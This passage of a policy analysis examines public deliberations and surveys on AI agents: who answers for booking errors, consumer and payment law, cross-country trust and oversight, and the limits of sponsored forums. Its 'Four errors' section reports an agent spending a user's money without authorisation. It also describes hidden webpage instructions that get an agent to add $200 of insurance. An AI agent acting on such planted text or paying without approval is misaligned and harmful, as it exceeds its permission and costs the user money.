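The 21-point gap is hard to interpret because the two questions differed. According to the project's snapshot of trust, participants rated how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, but how far they trusted companies "to do what is right". A woman who thinks a company was wrong to train its model on pirated books could still think its chatbot gives her good advice, so some of the gap may come from the wording. The project did find the same pattern in three separate rounds of about 1,000 people, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

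This gap gives some support to the demand that builders answer for errors. People who don't expect AI companies to do what is right have less reason to be content with a company's promise to look after customers when something goes wrong, and more reason to want an obligation that the company can't drop when refunds become expensive.

But distrust could also lead people to want someone other than the company to judge whether its agent made a mistake. If the woman in Lagos doesn't trust the company, she might prefer to deal with her bank or a court. People also hold those they trust responsible. A patient can trust her surgeon completely and still expect the hospital to pay if he operates on the wrong knee. People could therefore demand that builders answer for errors even without the trust gap, and the gap adds only a little support for that demand.

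A better test would check whether the participants who distrusted AI companies were also the ones who held builders accountable. The Collective Intelligence Project has published the Global Dialogues data, so researchers could check this in any round where the same people answered both questions.

### Four errors

The view that the builder is responsible is most convincing when an agent buys something unasked. If a user asks for a list of fares and the agent buys a ticket, the user has made no mistake and had no chance to prevent the agent's. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report on agent liability by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a reported case in which Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, spent a user's money without authorisation. The group warns that the same failure of safeguards could have allowed much larger losses. OpenAI, unlike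 the user, could have fixed those safeguards.

Even in this case, it isn't always obvious who the builder is. A travel company might sell the woman an agent that runs on a model from an AI laboratory. Suppose the travel company tells the model never to pay without permission, and the model pays anyway. The laboratory supplied a model that didn't follow an instruction, but the travel company connected it to her card and relied on that instruction when it could have installed a technical block on unapproved payments. The Global Dialogues result doesn't show whether people would hold the laboratory or the travel company accountable. The woman may not care, as long as one of them refunds her first and they settle the rest between themselves.

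Suppose instead that the agent shows her a summary saying "Friday 16 October, $600, refundable", and she reads and approves it, but the ticket isn't refundable. It would be strange to say her approval makes her responsible for the purchase, because she approved a refundable ticket. If the summary had correctly said "no refund" and she had approved it without reading it, the company would have a much better defence.

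A real dispute about a chatbot raised a similar question. As GZERO Media's *When AI makes mistakes, who can be held responsible?* recounts, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him to book and ask for a refund within 90 days, but according to another part of the website, the airline didn't give such refunds retroactively. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal didn't expect him to check one part of the website against another.

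The comparison isn't exact, because that chatbot spoke for the seller, while the woman's agent acts for her. The tribunal also held the airline responsible as the company that used the chatbot, regardless of who built it. Still, it would be odd to protect a customer less from a misleading statement by her own agent than from one by the seller's chatbot.

This case also matters for the final approval that the Industry-Wide Forum's participants wanted. Blackbox describes approval as "insurance" for people unsure who will protect them after a mistake, and only 39% of its respondents trusted existing rules to cover them. But a company could also blame a user for a mistake because she approved the action, and no published result from these exercises shows whether people think approving an action makes them responsible for it.

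The case for holding the builder responsible is weaker if a seller deceives the agent. If a fraudulent website advertises a flight that doesn't exist, and the fake would also have fooled a careful human, the seller is the wrongdoer and the builder may have done nothing wrong. But the page could also contain instructions, hidden from human visitors, for agents to add $200 of insurance. No human shopper would have fallen for that, and the builder knows more than the user about how such attacks work, so the builder has a duty to guard against them, even though the seller is more to blame.

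In either version, the party most at fault may be impossible to find. Americans might reasonably blame a criminal for a theft and still expect a bank to replace the stolen money. Likewise, a company could refund the woman and then try to recover the money from the seller. The Global Dialogues summary doesn't mention sellers. Blackbox offered respondents "the platform where the transaction happened", which only 14% chose, but that could equally mean an honest marketplace or a dishonest shop.

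The user bears more of the responsibility when her instruction was vague. If she writes on Wednesday 7 October that she wants to fly "next Friday", she could mean the 9th or the 16th. An agent that books the 9th has followed one ordinary reading of her words. But a human travel agent would probably have asked which she meant, and participants in the 2024 forum wanted AI agents to ask clarifying questions too.

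Some legal scholars approach this case through principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who has their own information and discretion. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies it to agents built on language models. The theory is useful here because instructions always leave something out. If the woman had to specify every detail of the trip, she might as well book it herself, so the agent has to judge when her words are clear enough. A builder could then be responsible for poor judgment, such as not asking about an ambiguous date on a non-refundable ticket, but not for every wrong guess about her taste in seats.

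The theory also assumes an agent that can respond to incentives. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, notes that traditional remedies such as bonuses, monitoring and penalties depend on actions people can understand and decisions made at a human pace. A human travel agent has a reason to check the date if a mistake could lose her the commission, but an AI agent earns none, so the incentive has to fall on a company that can change how the AI agent behaves.

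Blackbox asked about a very similar error, in which an agent books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Of the respondents, 14% would stop using the agent, 55% would limit it to non-financial tasks, and 31% would keep using it for everything and treat the mistake as user error. Because the last option combines continued use with self-blame, people who blamed the company but wanted to keep using the agent for everything had no suitable answer. The 31% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would blame themselves. The question also didn't specify whether the user had given the wrong date, a vague one or the right one.

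### What the law gives a user

None of the laws below would normally help a customer in Lagos, so suppose that the woman lives in Berlin or Los Angeles.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closest to the principle that the builder is responsible. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect even if nobody can show it was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume some of these points when the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove.

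However, the directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the claimant didn't use for work. If a defective health agent gave the woman in Berlin the wrong dose and she fell ill, she could claim compensation from its maker. She couldn't use the directive to recover $600 for a wrong ticket, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss, the kind for which the public demanded refunds. She might have a claim under her contract with the company, depending on the contract's terms and national law.

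California took a narrower step with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't entitle the woman in Los Angeles to a refund or give her a new right to sue. She would still have to prove her claim, and the company could still argue that it didn't cause the loss, couldn't have foreseen it, or shares the fault with her.

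The Californian rule also applies to people who use AI. If a user's agent sent a landlord false information that cost him money and he sued her, she couldn't defend herself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. Most participants in the Global Dialogues placed primary accountability on builders rather than users, but the Californian rule doesn't assign primary accountability to either.

Payment rules are a user's most direct route to a refund, and they don't require her to show that the agent's builder was at fault. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers if she reports them in time.

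The difficulty is deciding which payments count as "unauthorised". Regulation E generally excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave her card or access code, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Its drafters were thinking of people, such as a relative who borrows a card and overspends. If courts treated an AI agent the same way, the woman who connected her card might be unable to get her money back even for a purchase she never asked for. Under European rules, the answer depends on whether she consented to the payment in the form agreed with her bank, so she would have a stronger case if the agent bought something without any approval. Her case would be weaker if she had approved a misleading summary, because she would have consented to the payment, though not to the ticket she got.

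ITU describes a proposed "safe harbour" that would reduce the liability of companies that log and disclose what their agents do. A log could help the woman by showing whether she had asked for the 16th. But if keeping the log also protected the company from her claim, she could prove the error and still not get her money back. A rule that required logs without reducing liability would come much closer to what the Global Dialogues participants wanted, though companies would have less reason to support it.

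None of these rules specifically gives users a right to have a person step in, although human help received the highest percentage in the Global Dialogues. Colorado's law on automated decisions gives people a right to human review, but in a different situation.

### The deliberation on Colorado's AI act

Of these deliberations, the Stanford lab's Deliberative Poll on Colorado's AI act came closest to the subject of liability, because participants discussed the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop AI systems and of those that deploy them. They also discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing. The lab held the poll in October 2025, a month before the Industry-Wide Forum. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the poll, which involved 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

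But the act dealt with algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people, such as one that ranks job applicants. An applicant usually hasn't chosen the algorithm and may not know it exists. The woman in Lagos chose her agent and gave it instructions, so in some ways she is more like the employer who uses the algorithm. People who would hold that employer responsible for a bad decision might be less willing to hold themselves responsible for a bad booking. So whatever the participants concluded, their deliberation is evidence about a different question from who should answer for a user's own agent.

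Colorado has also changed the law since they discussed it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a new bill replaced the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination with a statement that existing discrimination laws apply. Companies that deploy these systems no longer need a detailed risk management policy or a lengthy impact assessment.

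According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*, people who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected and for a "meaningful human review", and the company has 30 days to respond. If a system breaks the state's discrimination law, developers and deployers are liable according to their relative fault. The bill creates no new right for individuals to sue. The legislature's summary of the bill explains that the state's attorney general enforces it and must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if that seems possible. A rejected applicant can therefore demand a human review, which is more than the woman in Lagos could demand under any of the rules on products or payments, but the bill itself doesn't entitle the applicant to any money.

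## How comfort with delegation differed between countries

Where the woman lives affects her chances of a refund and may also affect whether she would let an agent book the flight. The public summaries of the three exercises contain little about how willingness to delegate differs between countries. Most of their comparisons between countries or regions concern how much people use AI or whom they trust, neither of which is the same as comfort with delegation.

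### Comfort, use and trust

A woman in Lagos might ask a chatbot for recipes every day, distrust the company that makes it, and still let it book her flight because she would accept a bad seat. A man in Berlin might trust his government to regulate AI but never use AI himself. A survey of AI use would make Lagos look keener on AI, and a survey of trust in government might favour Berlin, but neither would measure people's willingness to let an AI make a booking.

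The largest study of use and trust comes from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which helped to fund it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and compared advanced with emerging economies:

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
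| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 65% | 84% |
| Have had some AI training | 32% | 50% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 51% | 74% |

People in emerging economies scored higher on every measure than people in advanced economies, but in both groups more people use AI regularly than trust it. In emerging economies, 80% use it regularly and only 57% trust it, so at least 23% must use it regularly without trusting it. The same subtraction gives at least 19% in advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues found that people rate AI's technical ability more highly than its safety, security and ethics, which helps explain why they use systems they are wary of.

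None of these measures is about delegation. Wheeler and colleagues did ask about delegation, use and trust separately. They also asked whether the provider's interests matched the user's, which is closer to trust in a company. But comparing countries would require asking the same questions outside the United States.

### What the forums found in each country

The 2024 Meta forum took place in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, all of which KPMG's *The age of Intelligence* (2025), a companion to the Melbourne study, classes as emerging economies. The forum's results therefore can't show whether people in advanced economies are more cautious about agents. They could show differences among the five countries, but the public summaries mostly describe "participants" as a whole.

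The summaries don't rank the countries on consent, autonomy or human-likeness, the three subjects on which a comparison would be most useful. It's therefore unclear from them whether, for example, Saudi participants were keener on human-like agents than Nigerians, or where the five samples came closest to agreeing.

Pooling results across countries can also hide a disagreement between them. Suppose that 75% of participants in each of four countries supported a proposal and 40% did in the fifth. With samples of equal size, overall support would be 68%. A summary could accurately state that most participants supported the proposal and leave out that most participants in the fifth country didn't.

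The only country figure in the text of CDDRL's overview is the share of Turkish participants who had used AI, which rose from nearly 70% before the forum to 84% after it. If the Turkish sample had 177 people, about 25 more of them reported having used AI in the second survey. They may have tried a chatbot between the surveys or learned from the briefing that something they already used was AI. Either way, the increase doesn't show that participants became more willing to let an agent act for them.

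CDDRL also reports large increases in people's sense of AI's benefits "in several countries", without naming them. Serban's finding on Indian support for control over data settings is more closely related to consent, but it isn't evidence that Indians differed from anyone else, because we don't know the equivalent changes in the other four countries.

The only published comparison between the United States and India from the Industry-Wide Forum is Meta's report that participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents. The findings on final approval and on medical and financial tasks combine the two countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes its samples as nationally representative of each country and offers a full briefing on request, so it may well be able to provide separate results.

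The Melbourne study gives some reason to expect Indians to be more open to agents than Americans, since India is in its emerging group and the United States is in its advanced group. But this is only a guess about delegation, and the average for a group of countries can be a poor guide to any one of them.

Comparing Nigerians in the 2024 forum with Americans in the 2025 forum would mix differences between countries with changes in attitudes over the year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. India took part in both forums, so Indian participants' answers to a question worded identically at both would help separate the two effects.

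### How large a difference the samples could detect

Even complete country results would leave many small differences uncertain. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. With 177 people, the margin is largest at 7.4 percentage points, when p is 50%.

The margin of error for a difference between two countries is larger than the margin for either country alone, because chance affects both results. Squaring the two margins, adding them and taking the square root gives about 10.4 points for two samples of 177. So if 60% of Nigerians and 52% of Turks supported a proposal, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

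| Sample | People per country | Margin for one country | Margin for a difference between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Meta forum | About 177 | 7 points | 10 points |
| Industry-Wide Forum, if split equally | About 250 | 6 points | 9 points |
| Global Dialogues, with 1,000 people in 70 countries | About 14 | 26 points | 37 points |
| Melbourne study | About 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

A result from 14 people is almost useless as an estimate for a country. If half of them wanted an agent to ask before paying, the share in the whole country could be from about a quarter to three quarters. Some countries had more participants than the average of 14, but others had even fewer.

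These margins assume simple random sampling, in which everyone in the population has the same chance of selection and each person is selected independently. None of these studies quite meets that assumption. For example, the regional quotas in the Global Dialogues don't correct for any differences in opinion between people who join online studies and people who never would.

Forum participants also discuss the proposals together before the second survey, so nine people in a group may give more similar answers than nine strangers would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar its members' answers are, from 0 (no more similar than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.05, a fairly modest value, 177 people in groups of nine would provide about as much information as 126 independent people.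 The margin of error for one country would rise from 7.4 to 8.7 points, and the margin for a difference between two countries from 10.4 to 12.3.

Looking for the proposals on which countries differed most makes chance findings more likely. Five countries form ten pairs, so nineteen proposals allow 190 comparisons. Even if all five populations held identical views, about nine or ten of those comparisons would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance. A 12-point gap picked out as the largest of 190 is therefore much weaker evidence than the same gap on a proposal chosen beforehand.

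Similar percentages don't prove that two countries agree. If 60% of Americans and 61% of Indians supported a proposal, with 250 people surveyed in each country, the true gap could still be as large as about ten points. The forums were better designed to measure changes of opinion within a country, which are usually easier to detect because the same people answer both surveys and their individual differences largely cancel out.

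### The regional pattern in the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project avoids tiny country samples by comparing regions. Its account of the sixth round, *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, describes a different mix of attitudes in each region. The table adds a percentage for Asia from the project's announcement of the round.

| Region | Trust in AI companies | Trust in government | Oversight wanted |
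|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Higher (31.9%) | Lower | Not reported |
| Europe | Lower | Higher | Not reported |
| Africa and the Middle East | Not reported; moderate trust in AI overall | Not reported | Strong desire for human oversight |
| North America | Not reported; optimism about innovation | Not reported; scepticism about accountability | Not reported |

The post doesn't describe Latin America. "Moderate" trust in Africa and "higher" trust in Asia can't be ranked against each other, because one concerns AI in general and the other concerns the companies that make it.

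Even the figure for Asia is puzzling, because the supposedly high 31.9% is slightly below the worldwide average. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025 reports that about 34% of people worldwide trusted AI companies. If the two figures came from the same people and 55% of them were in Asia, average trust in the rest of the world would be about 37%. Asia could still be above Europe, but only if people elsewhere, perhaps in Africa or Latin America, trusted AI companies considerably more.

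The Collective Intelligence Project doesn't specify which round produced the 31.9%, so the figures may also come from different rounds. Or "high" may mean high compared with Asians' trust in their governments, in which case the finding doesn't show that they trust AI companies more than people elsewhere do.

Sampling error makes the comparison with Europe less certain too. If a round of 1,032 people followed world population, it would include more than 550 people from Asia outside the Middle East, about 95 from Europe and about 50 from the United States and Canada. The margins of error would be about 4 points for Asia, 10 for Europe and 14 for the United States and Canada. Trust in AI companies would have to be around 11 points lower in Europe than in Asia for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With only 50 people from the United States and Canada, the sample could appear "split" even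 if a clear majority of the public there leaned one way.

The Collective Intelligence Project reports that people around the world consistently trust family doctors most and AI chatbots second, with elected representatives and civil servants among the least trusted. If this ranking holds in Europe, Europeans may trust regulators more than technology companies but still have little trust in their politicians.

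### How the Melbourne study compares

The Melbourne study supports part of this pattern. Most of its European countries are advanced economies, where people trusted AI less, which fits the low European confidence in technology companies. People in advanced economies also disagreed about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, much like the divided North Americans in the Global Dialogues. Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and most of the study's Middle Eastern countries are in the more trusting group. That group's average of 57% is probably compatible with "moderate" trust, though the word is too vague to test this properly.

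The study also gives a reason to doubt that Asia is a useful category. KPMG lists India and mainland China as emerging economies, but South Korea and Singapore as advanced ones. If the gap between the two groups also holds within Asia, a regional average depends mainly on how many Indians and Singaporeans took part.

The averages for advanced and emerging economies are not evidence for or against the rest of the pattern, that Europeans trust government more than companies and Asians trust companies more than government. The main trust question was about AI systems, and someone can trust a system without trusting its maker or the state.

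KPMG suggests that people in emerging economies may be more optimistic because AI fills gaps there, such as a shortage of doctors. This is plausible for delegation too. Someone who can't get an appointment for weeks may accept an agent's help with a medical task when a patient with a good family doctor would refuse it. But the study didn't test this explanation by comparing people with and without access to a doctor.

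Some of the gap could also come from who answered the survey. Gillespie and colleagues used online research panels that they describe as representative, and found that younger, wealthier and university-educated people trusted AI more. If panels in emerging economies contained too many such people, trust there would look higher than it is. Suppose graduates made up 20% of a country's population but 60% of its panel, and 65% of graduates trusted AI compared with 45% of everyone else. Measured trust would be 57%, while true trust would be 49%. Surveying more people from the same panel wouldn't reduce this error.

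Weighting the answers by education would correct the bias in this example, but not if online panellists also differed from other graduates in their enthusiasm for technology. The 18-point gap is probably too large for the make-up of the panels to explain entirely, but their make-up may still exaggerate the difference between people in emerging and advanced economies.

### Whether oversight follows trust

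The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that the oversight people ask for "often correlates" with whether their society leans towards trusting institutions or technology. It gives no statistic and doesn't say which way the correlation runs. People who trust their government might want more oversight of agents because they expect it to work, or less because they assume regulators have already dealt with the dangers.

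It also matters whether the user or a regulator does the overseeing. The woman oversees her agent when it shows her a flight and waits for her approval, while a regulator inspects the company's agents. A German who trusts his regulator might support strict inspections and therefore be happy to let an agent book without asking. The hypothesis could then hold for regulation but not for whether people want to confirm what an agent does.

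The project hasn't reported trust in companies, trust in government and the wish for oversight together for any region, so the published results don't establish how the three are related. The closest results are from Africa and the Middle East, where people had moderate trust in AI and a strong desire for human oversight. This shows that people can be fairly trusting and still want somebody to check what an agent does.

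The Melbourne study also casts doubt on whether people lean towards either institutions or technology. KPMG reports that people were more willing to trust AI if they believed that laws and organisations' own rules would make it safe, so confidence in institutions may increase trust in technology instead of replacing it. Similarly, 69% of respondents expected national governments to regulate AI and 71% expected governments and industry to do so together, which means at least 40% expected both.

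To test this hypothesis properly, researchers would ask the same people how far they trust AI companies, how far they trust their government to regulate AI, and whether an agent should ask before an action such as making a $600 payment. They could look for a link among individuals in any round of the Global Dialogues that contains all three questions. But the hypothesis is about societies, and a link among individuals doesn't guarantee one between countries. Within every country, people who trust AI companies might want less oversight, while the countries with the most trust might want more oversight for some other reason, such as frequent online fraud.

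The number of countries matters more than the number of people when testing a claim about societies. With five regions, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant, because the usual threshold is 0.88. With 47 countries, as in the Melbourne study, the threshold falls to about 0.29. Each country would also need several hundred respondents, or errors in its averages would obscure any real relationship.

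Existing surveys already include some of the necessary questions. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers how much respondents in 25 countries trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. Pew's next survey could add a question about when an agent should ask for approval. Researchers would still have to account for income and experience with AI, since the Melbourne results show that countries differ on several of these factors at once.

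An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could describe the same booking agent to three randomly assigned groups, telling one that a public regulator inspects it, another that only the company does, and the third nothing about inspections. They would then ask each group when the agent should seek approval. If trust in institutions influences how much oversight people want, hearing about the regulator should change the answers most in countries where people trust regulators. If people there became less insistent on approving each payment, they would be treating public oversight as a substitute for their own.

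## How far the results show considered opinion, and what companies did with them

A survey experiment like that one would record how people react to a few sentences about an agent. The two Stanford forums demanded much more of each participant, in the hope that their answers would be worth more. The argument for giving those answers extra weight goes roughly like this:

1. People who have learned about a subject and heard opposing reasons give better guidance than people who answer a survey cold.
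2. Participants in the two forums had learned about agents and heard opposing reasons.
3. Their answers therefore deserve more weight than the answers to an ordinary survey.

James Fishkin argues in CDDRL's *Science and Technology* that the 2023 forum on chatbots revealed the public's "considered judgments", because participants had grappled with the pros and cons of each proposal and questioned "panels of competing experts". His argument doesn't apply to the Global Dialogues, whose participants had neither a briefing nor experts.

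### Whether informed people give better guidance

If a pollster rang the woman in Lagos and asked whether an agent should remember her trips, she might say yes because she is tired of typing her passport number. She might not realise that the agent would have to store the number, or that it could remember her favourite seat and nothing else. After an afternoon of reading and discussion, she might still say yes, but she would have considered both points, so her answer would be more useful to a company designing memory settings.

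Deliberation is more useful for finding out which protections people would want if they understood the product than for predicting what customers will do. A company that wants to predict how many customers will turn on memory next month would probably do better with a survey of people who haven't deliberated, since almost none of those customers will have attended a forum. Informed people's preferences can also be a poor fit for uninformed users. People who have just learned what each kind of data does might ask for twelve separate switches, which most users would never touch.

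Alice Siu, who has organised hundreds of Deliberative Polls, writes in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that deliberation makes people "more informed and better equipped to weigh competing tradeoffs". Researchers can use factual questions to test whether people are more informed. Testing whether they weigh trade-offs better is much harder, because there is no agreed answer to how much privacy someone should give up for convenience.

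The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that differences of opinion between people who had used AI and people who hadn't generally narrowed after deliberation at the 2023 forum. This is some indirect evidence that unfamiliarity had caused part of the disagreement. But opinions would also converge if everyone picked up the same slant from the same briefing, and we would need evidence about what participants learned to tell the two explanations apart.

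### What participants learned

CDDRL reports that after the 2024 forum, participants understood some facts about AI better but still struggled with the more technical ones. It gives the example of hallucination, in which an AI system produces false or nonsensical output. CDDRL attributes hallucination mostly to flawed training data, but a language model can also produce false statements when its training data are accurate, because it generates plausible text without necessarily checking it.

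People who don't know that agents can hallucinate could easily overrate final approval as a safeguard. Many people would feel safe with an agent that shows them a summary before it pays, but reading the summary carefully won't protect them if the agent has written "refundable" about a ticket that isn't. The people who favoured final approval were at the Industry-Wide Forum, not the 2024 forum, and neither Stanford's nor Meta's summary reports what they knew about hallucination. They may well have had the same difficulty as the 2024 participants.

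There is better evidence that participants heard opposing arguments. Before the 2024 discussions, the organisers gave them background material and a list of benefits and drawbacks. CDDRL also reports that participants rated the forum highly and felt it had exposed them to other perspectives. In 2023, participants rated their event 8 out of 10 or higher, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

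High ratings suggest that people felt able to speak and found the day worthwhile, but they are a poor test of balance because participants may not notice when an argument is missing. A better test would be to examine what people said in the small groups and whether those who changed their minds had heard reasons on both sides. CDDRL says future reports will analyze the arguments participants used.

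Participants were therefore only partly informed. They knew more than they had before, and probably more than most people who answer surveys about agents, but they didn't fully understand one of the main ways agents go wrong.

### What changed, and what the control group adds

The changes that CDDRL reports from the 2024 forum were mostly favourable to AI. Each could have causes other than the forum:

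| What changed | Reported result | What else could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish participants who had used AI | Nearly 70% → 84% | AI products spreading, or people realising that they already used AI |
| Interest in AI | Up, no figure | Bored participants leaving before the second survey |
| Sense of AI's benefits | Up a lot in several countries, no figures | Good news about AI between the surveys |
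| Agreement that agents save companies time and resources | Up, no figure | Experience with AI at work |
| Agreement that agents help people become more creative | Up, no figure | People trying out AI after the first survey |
| Agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI | Down, no figure | Bad news about AI companions |
| Agreement that more proactive agents are intrusive | Down, no figure | People getting used to such features |
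| Knowledge of facts about AI | Better, except on technical points | People looking up answers after the first survey |

CDDRL describes the increases in use and interest as statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but something other than the forum could still have caused them. The control group is meant to rule this out. For example, if use had also risen by 14 points among the Turkish controls, the forum would account for none of the deliberators' increase.

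This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the forum, which is reasonable because they were similar at the start. The main remaining worry is that people who found the subject dull may have been more likely to abandon the discussions than the surveys, since deliberating takes more effort than filling in two surveys. That would make the deliberators look keener on AI.

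The public summaries don't report how opinion changed in the control group, so they show that opinion changed among people who attended the forum, but not how much of the change the forum caused.

This doesn't matter much to a company that only wants to know what informed people think, since it needs the deliberators' final answers, whatever caused them. But showing that people's views of AI improve *because* they learn about it requires the comparison.

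### Who chose the questions

Critics can object that the forums' sponsors decided what the public would discuss. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the Industry-Wide Forum as a way to gather feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering". For its own forums, Meta looks for significant, difficult and broad topics, and it develops the educational material with the lab and other outside experts.

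A sponsor can influence the result this way even if everything it writes is fair. Participants in the 2024 forum considered how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, which presupposes that agents should provide them. Questions that could embarrass a sponsor, such as who pays when an agent errs, may be left off the agenda. The lab's October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI act started from a law instead, so its participants discussed what companies should have to do.

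Outside review is a partial answer. Reviewers like those who vetted the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing can correct a misleading statistic or add a missing argument against a proposal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab doesn't describe the Forum's reviewers as having any say over the agenda, so it is less clear whether they could have added a question the companies didn't want to ask.

The choice of experts raises a similar concern. Fishkin describes panels of "competing experts", whereas Meta says "industry experts" answered the questions. Both descriptions can be accurate if the industry experts disagreed with one another, but two engineers who disagree about how an agent should ask for permission may still agree that the agent should exist.

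The published findings of the two forums on agents include no option to answer "don't build this", though the summaries leave out most of the proposals. Participants could presumably still give every version of a feature a low rating, but a summary that reports only which version they preferred would hide their opposition. For example, a participant who dislikes the whole idea of agents might rate culturally tailored ones 3 out of 10 and standardised ones 1 out of 10. In such a summary, she would look like a supporter of tailored agents.

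Publishing the average rating for each proposal would solve much of this problem, because two low averages would show that people disliked both versions. Asking whether companies should offer the feature at all would be even better, and would add one line to the survey.

### Features that come with safeguards

Another objection is that some proposals combined a feature with a protection, so support for the proposal does not show that participants supported the feature itself. Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum became more open to agents in medicine and finance if the agents had safeguards for privacy or user control. They may have liked the safeguards and merely tolerated the agents.

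Organisers can separate the two by testing several versions of one proposal. The figures below are invented:

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| An agent may pay the user's bills | 30% |
| An agent may pay the user's bills if it deletes her bank data afterwards | 35% |
| An agent may pay the user's bills if she approves each payment | 60% |
| An agent may pay the user's bills if it does both | 65% |

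Here requiring approval adds 30 points to support, and deleting the data adds only five. An organiser who tested only the last version would find 65% support but not know how much each safeguard contributed. A company could then keep the cheap safeguard, drop the important one and still claim public support.

The 2023 forum shows that Deliberative Polls can test features separately. Its participants rated memory both with and without the user's knowledge, so we know that telling the user made a large difference to the ratings. The lab may have separated the safeguards in 2025 too, but both the lab and Meta report them as a group.

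One argument for the bundled version is that people don't encounter features on their own. If a company intends to sell an agent that always asks before paying, it makes sense to ask people about exactly that agent. The support they express is real, but it applies only to the agent as described. If the company later removes the approval step to make the product faster, it can no longer cite the forum as evidence of support.

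### Growing optimism at a company's event

Participants left the 2024 forum more positive about AI than when they arrived. They may have learned about benefits they hadn't known of. But the company that held the forum sells AI, and people may also think better of a famous company's products after being paid, treated courteously and given a chance to influence the company.

Comparison with the control group can't separate these explanations, because its members got neither the information nor the pleasant treatment. Organisers would need another group to attend an equally pleasant event, run by the same company, on an unrelated subject. If that group also became keener on AI, the pleasant treatment would explain part of the change.

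Research on a related kind of participation suggests that the worry is reasonable. In Fell (2026), *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, 12 people in Britain helped design agents to represent their own preferences about household energy. Each participant completed a survey, and a language model used the answers to write a description of them. The participant then corrected the description and tested the agent in an interview. Finally, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about the same five energy scenarios.

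Most participants thought their agents represented them well, and some felt the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. But the agents' answers matched the participants' own only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive than the participants and much more similar to one another. Fell argues that taking part can be an "overtrust engine" that increases people's trust while hiding the agent's faults.

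The study is small, and designing one's own agent is more personal than discussing policy with strangers. It also had no comparison group of people who received a finished agent without helping to make it, so it can't show how much taking part increased trust. But it does show that people can feel well represented when they aren't, which is a reason not to treat participants' satisfaction with a forum as proof that it worked.

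Opinions at Meta's forums also moved in directions that a company selling AI would be unlikely to choose, which is the best reply to the objection. In 2024, the share of participants who believed that AI would make people less lonely fell. In 2023, support for chatbots using past conversations without the user's knowledge fell in all four countries. After the wearables forum, few of the American participants supported glasses that start recording without being told to. If the forums had simply made people fonder of AI, at least some of these results should have gone the other way.

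This makes it unlikely that general goodwill explains all the results. It could still partly explain why people came to see more benefits in AI, since a participant can warm to AI in general while becoming stricter about a particular feature. The results on particular features are therefore more trustworthy than the general optimism.

### How the official summaries differ

Most readers will learn about the forums from short summaries, and the three main summaries of the 2024 forum select different findings:

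| Finding | Stanford lab's announcement | CDDRL's brief | Meta's page, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that remember | Support, "especially if" users have transparency and control | Users should make an active choice | Support, "as long as" users have transparency and control |
| Culturally tailored agents | Support | No mention | Support |
| Human-like agents that respond to emotions | Support | Users should know when this happens | No mention |
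| Clarifying questions | No mention | Support | Support |
| Transparency and control on every topic | Consistent support | Majority support for transparency and consent | Only a general reference to guardrails |
| Agents completing tasks without the user's knowledge | No mention | Less comfort | No mention |
| Educating people before they use AI | No mention | Support | No mention |

The most conspicuous difference between the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement and Meta's page is the finding about human-like AI. It is one of only four findings in the announcement, but Meta leaves it out and gives no reason. The finding would support a product Meta might like to sell, so Meta can't have omitted it simply because it was unwelcome.

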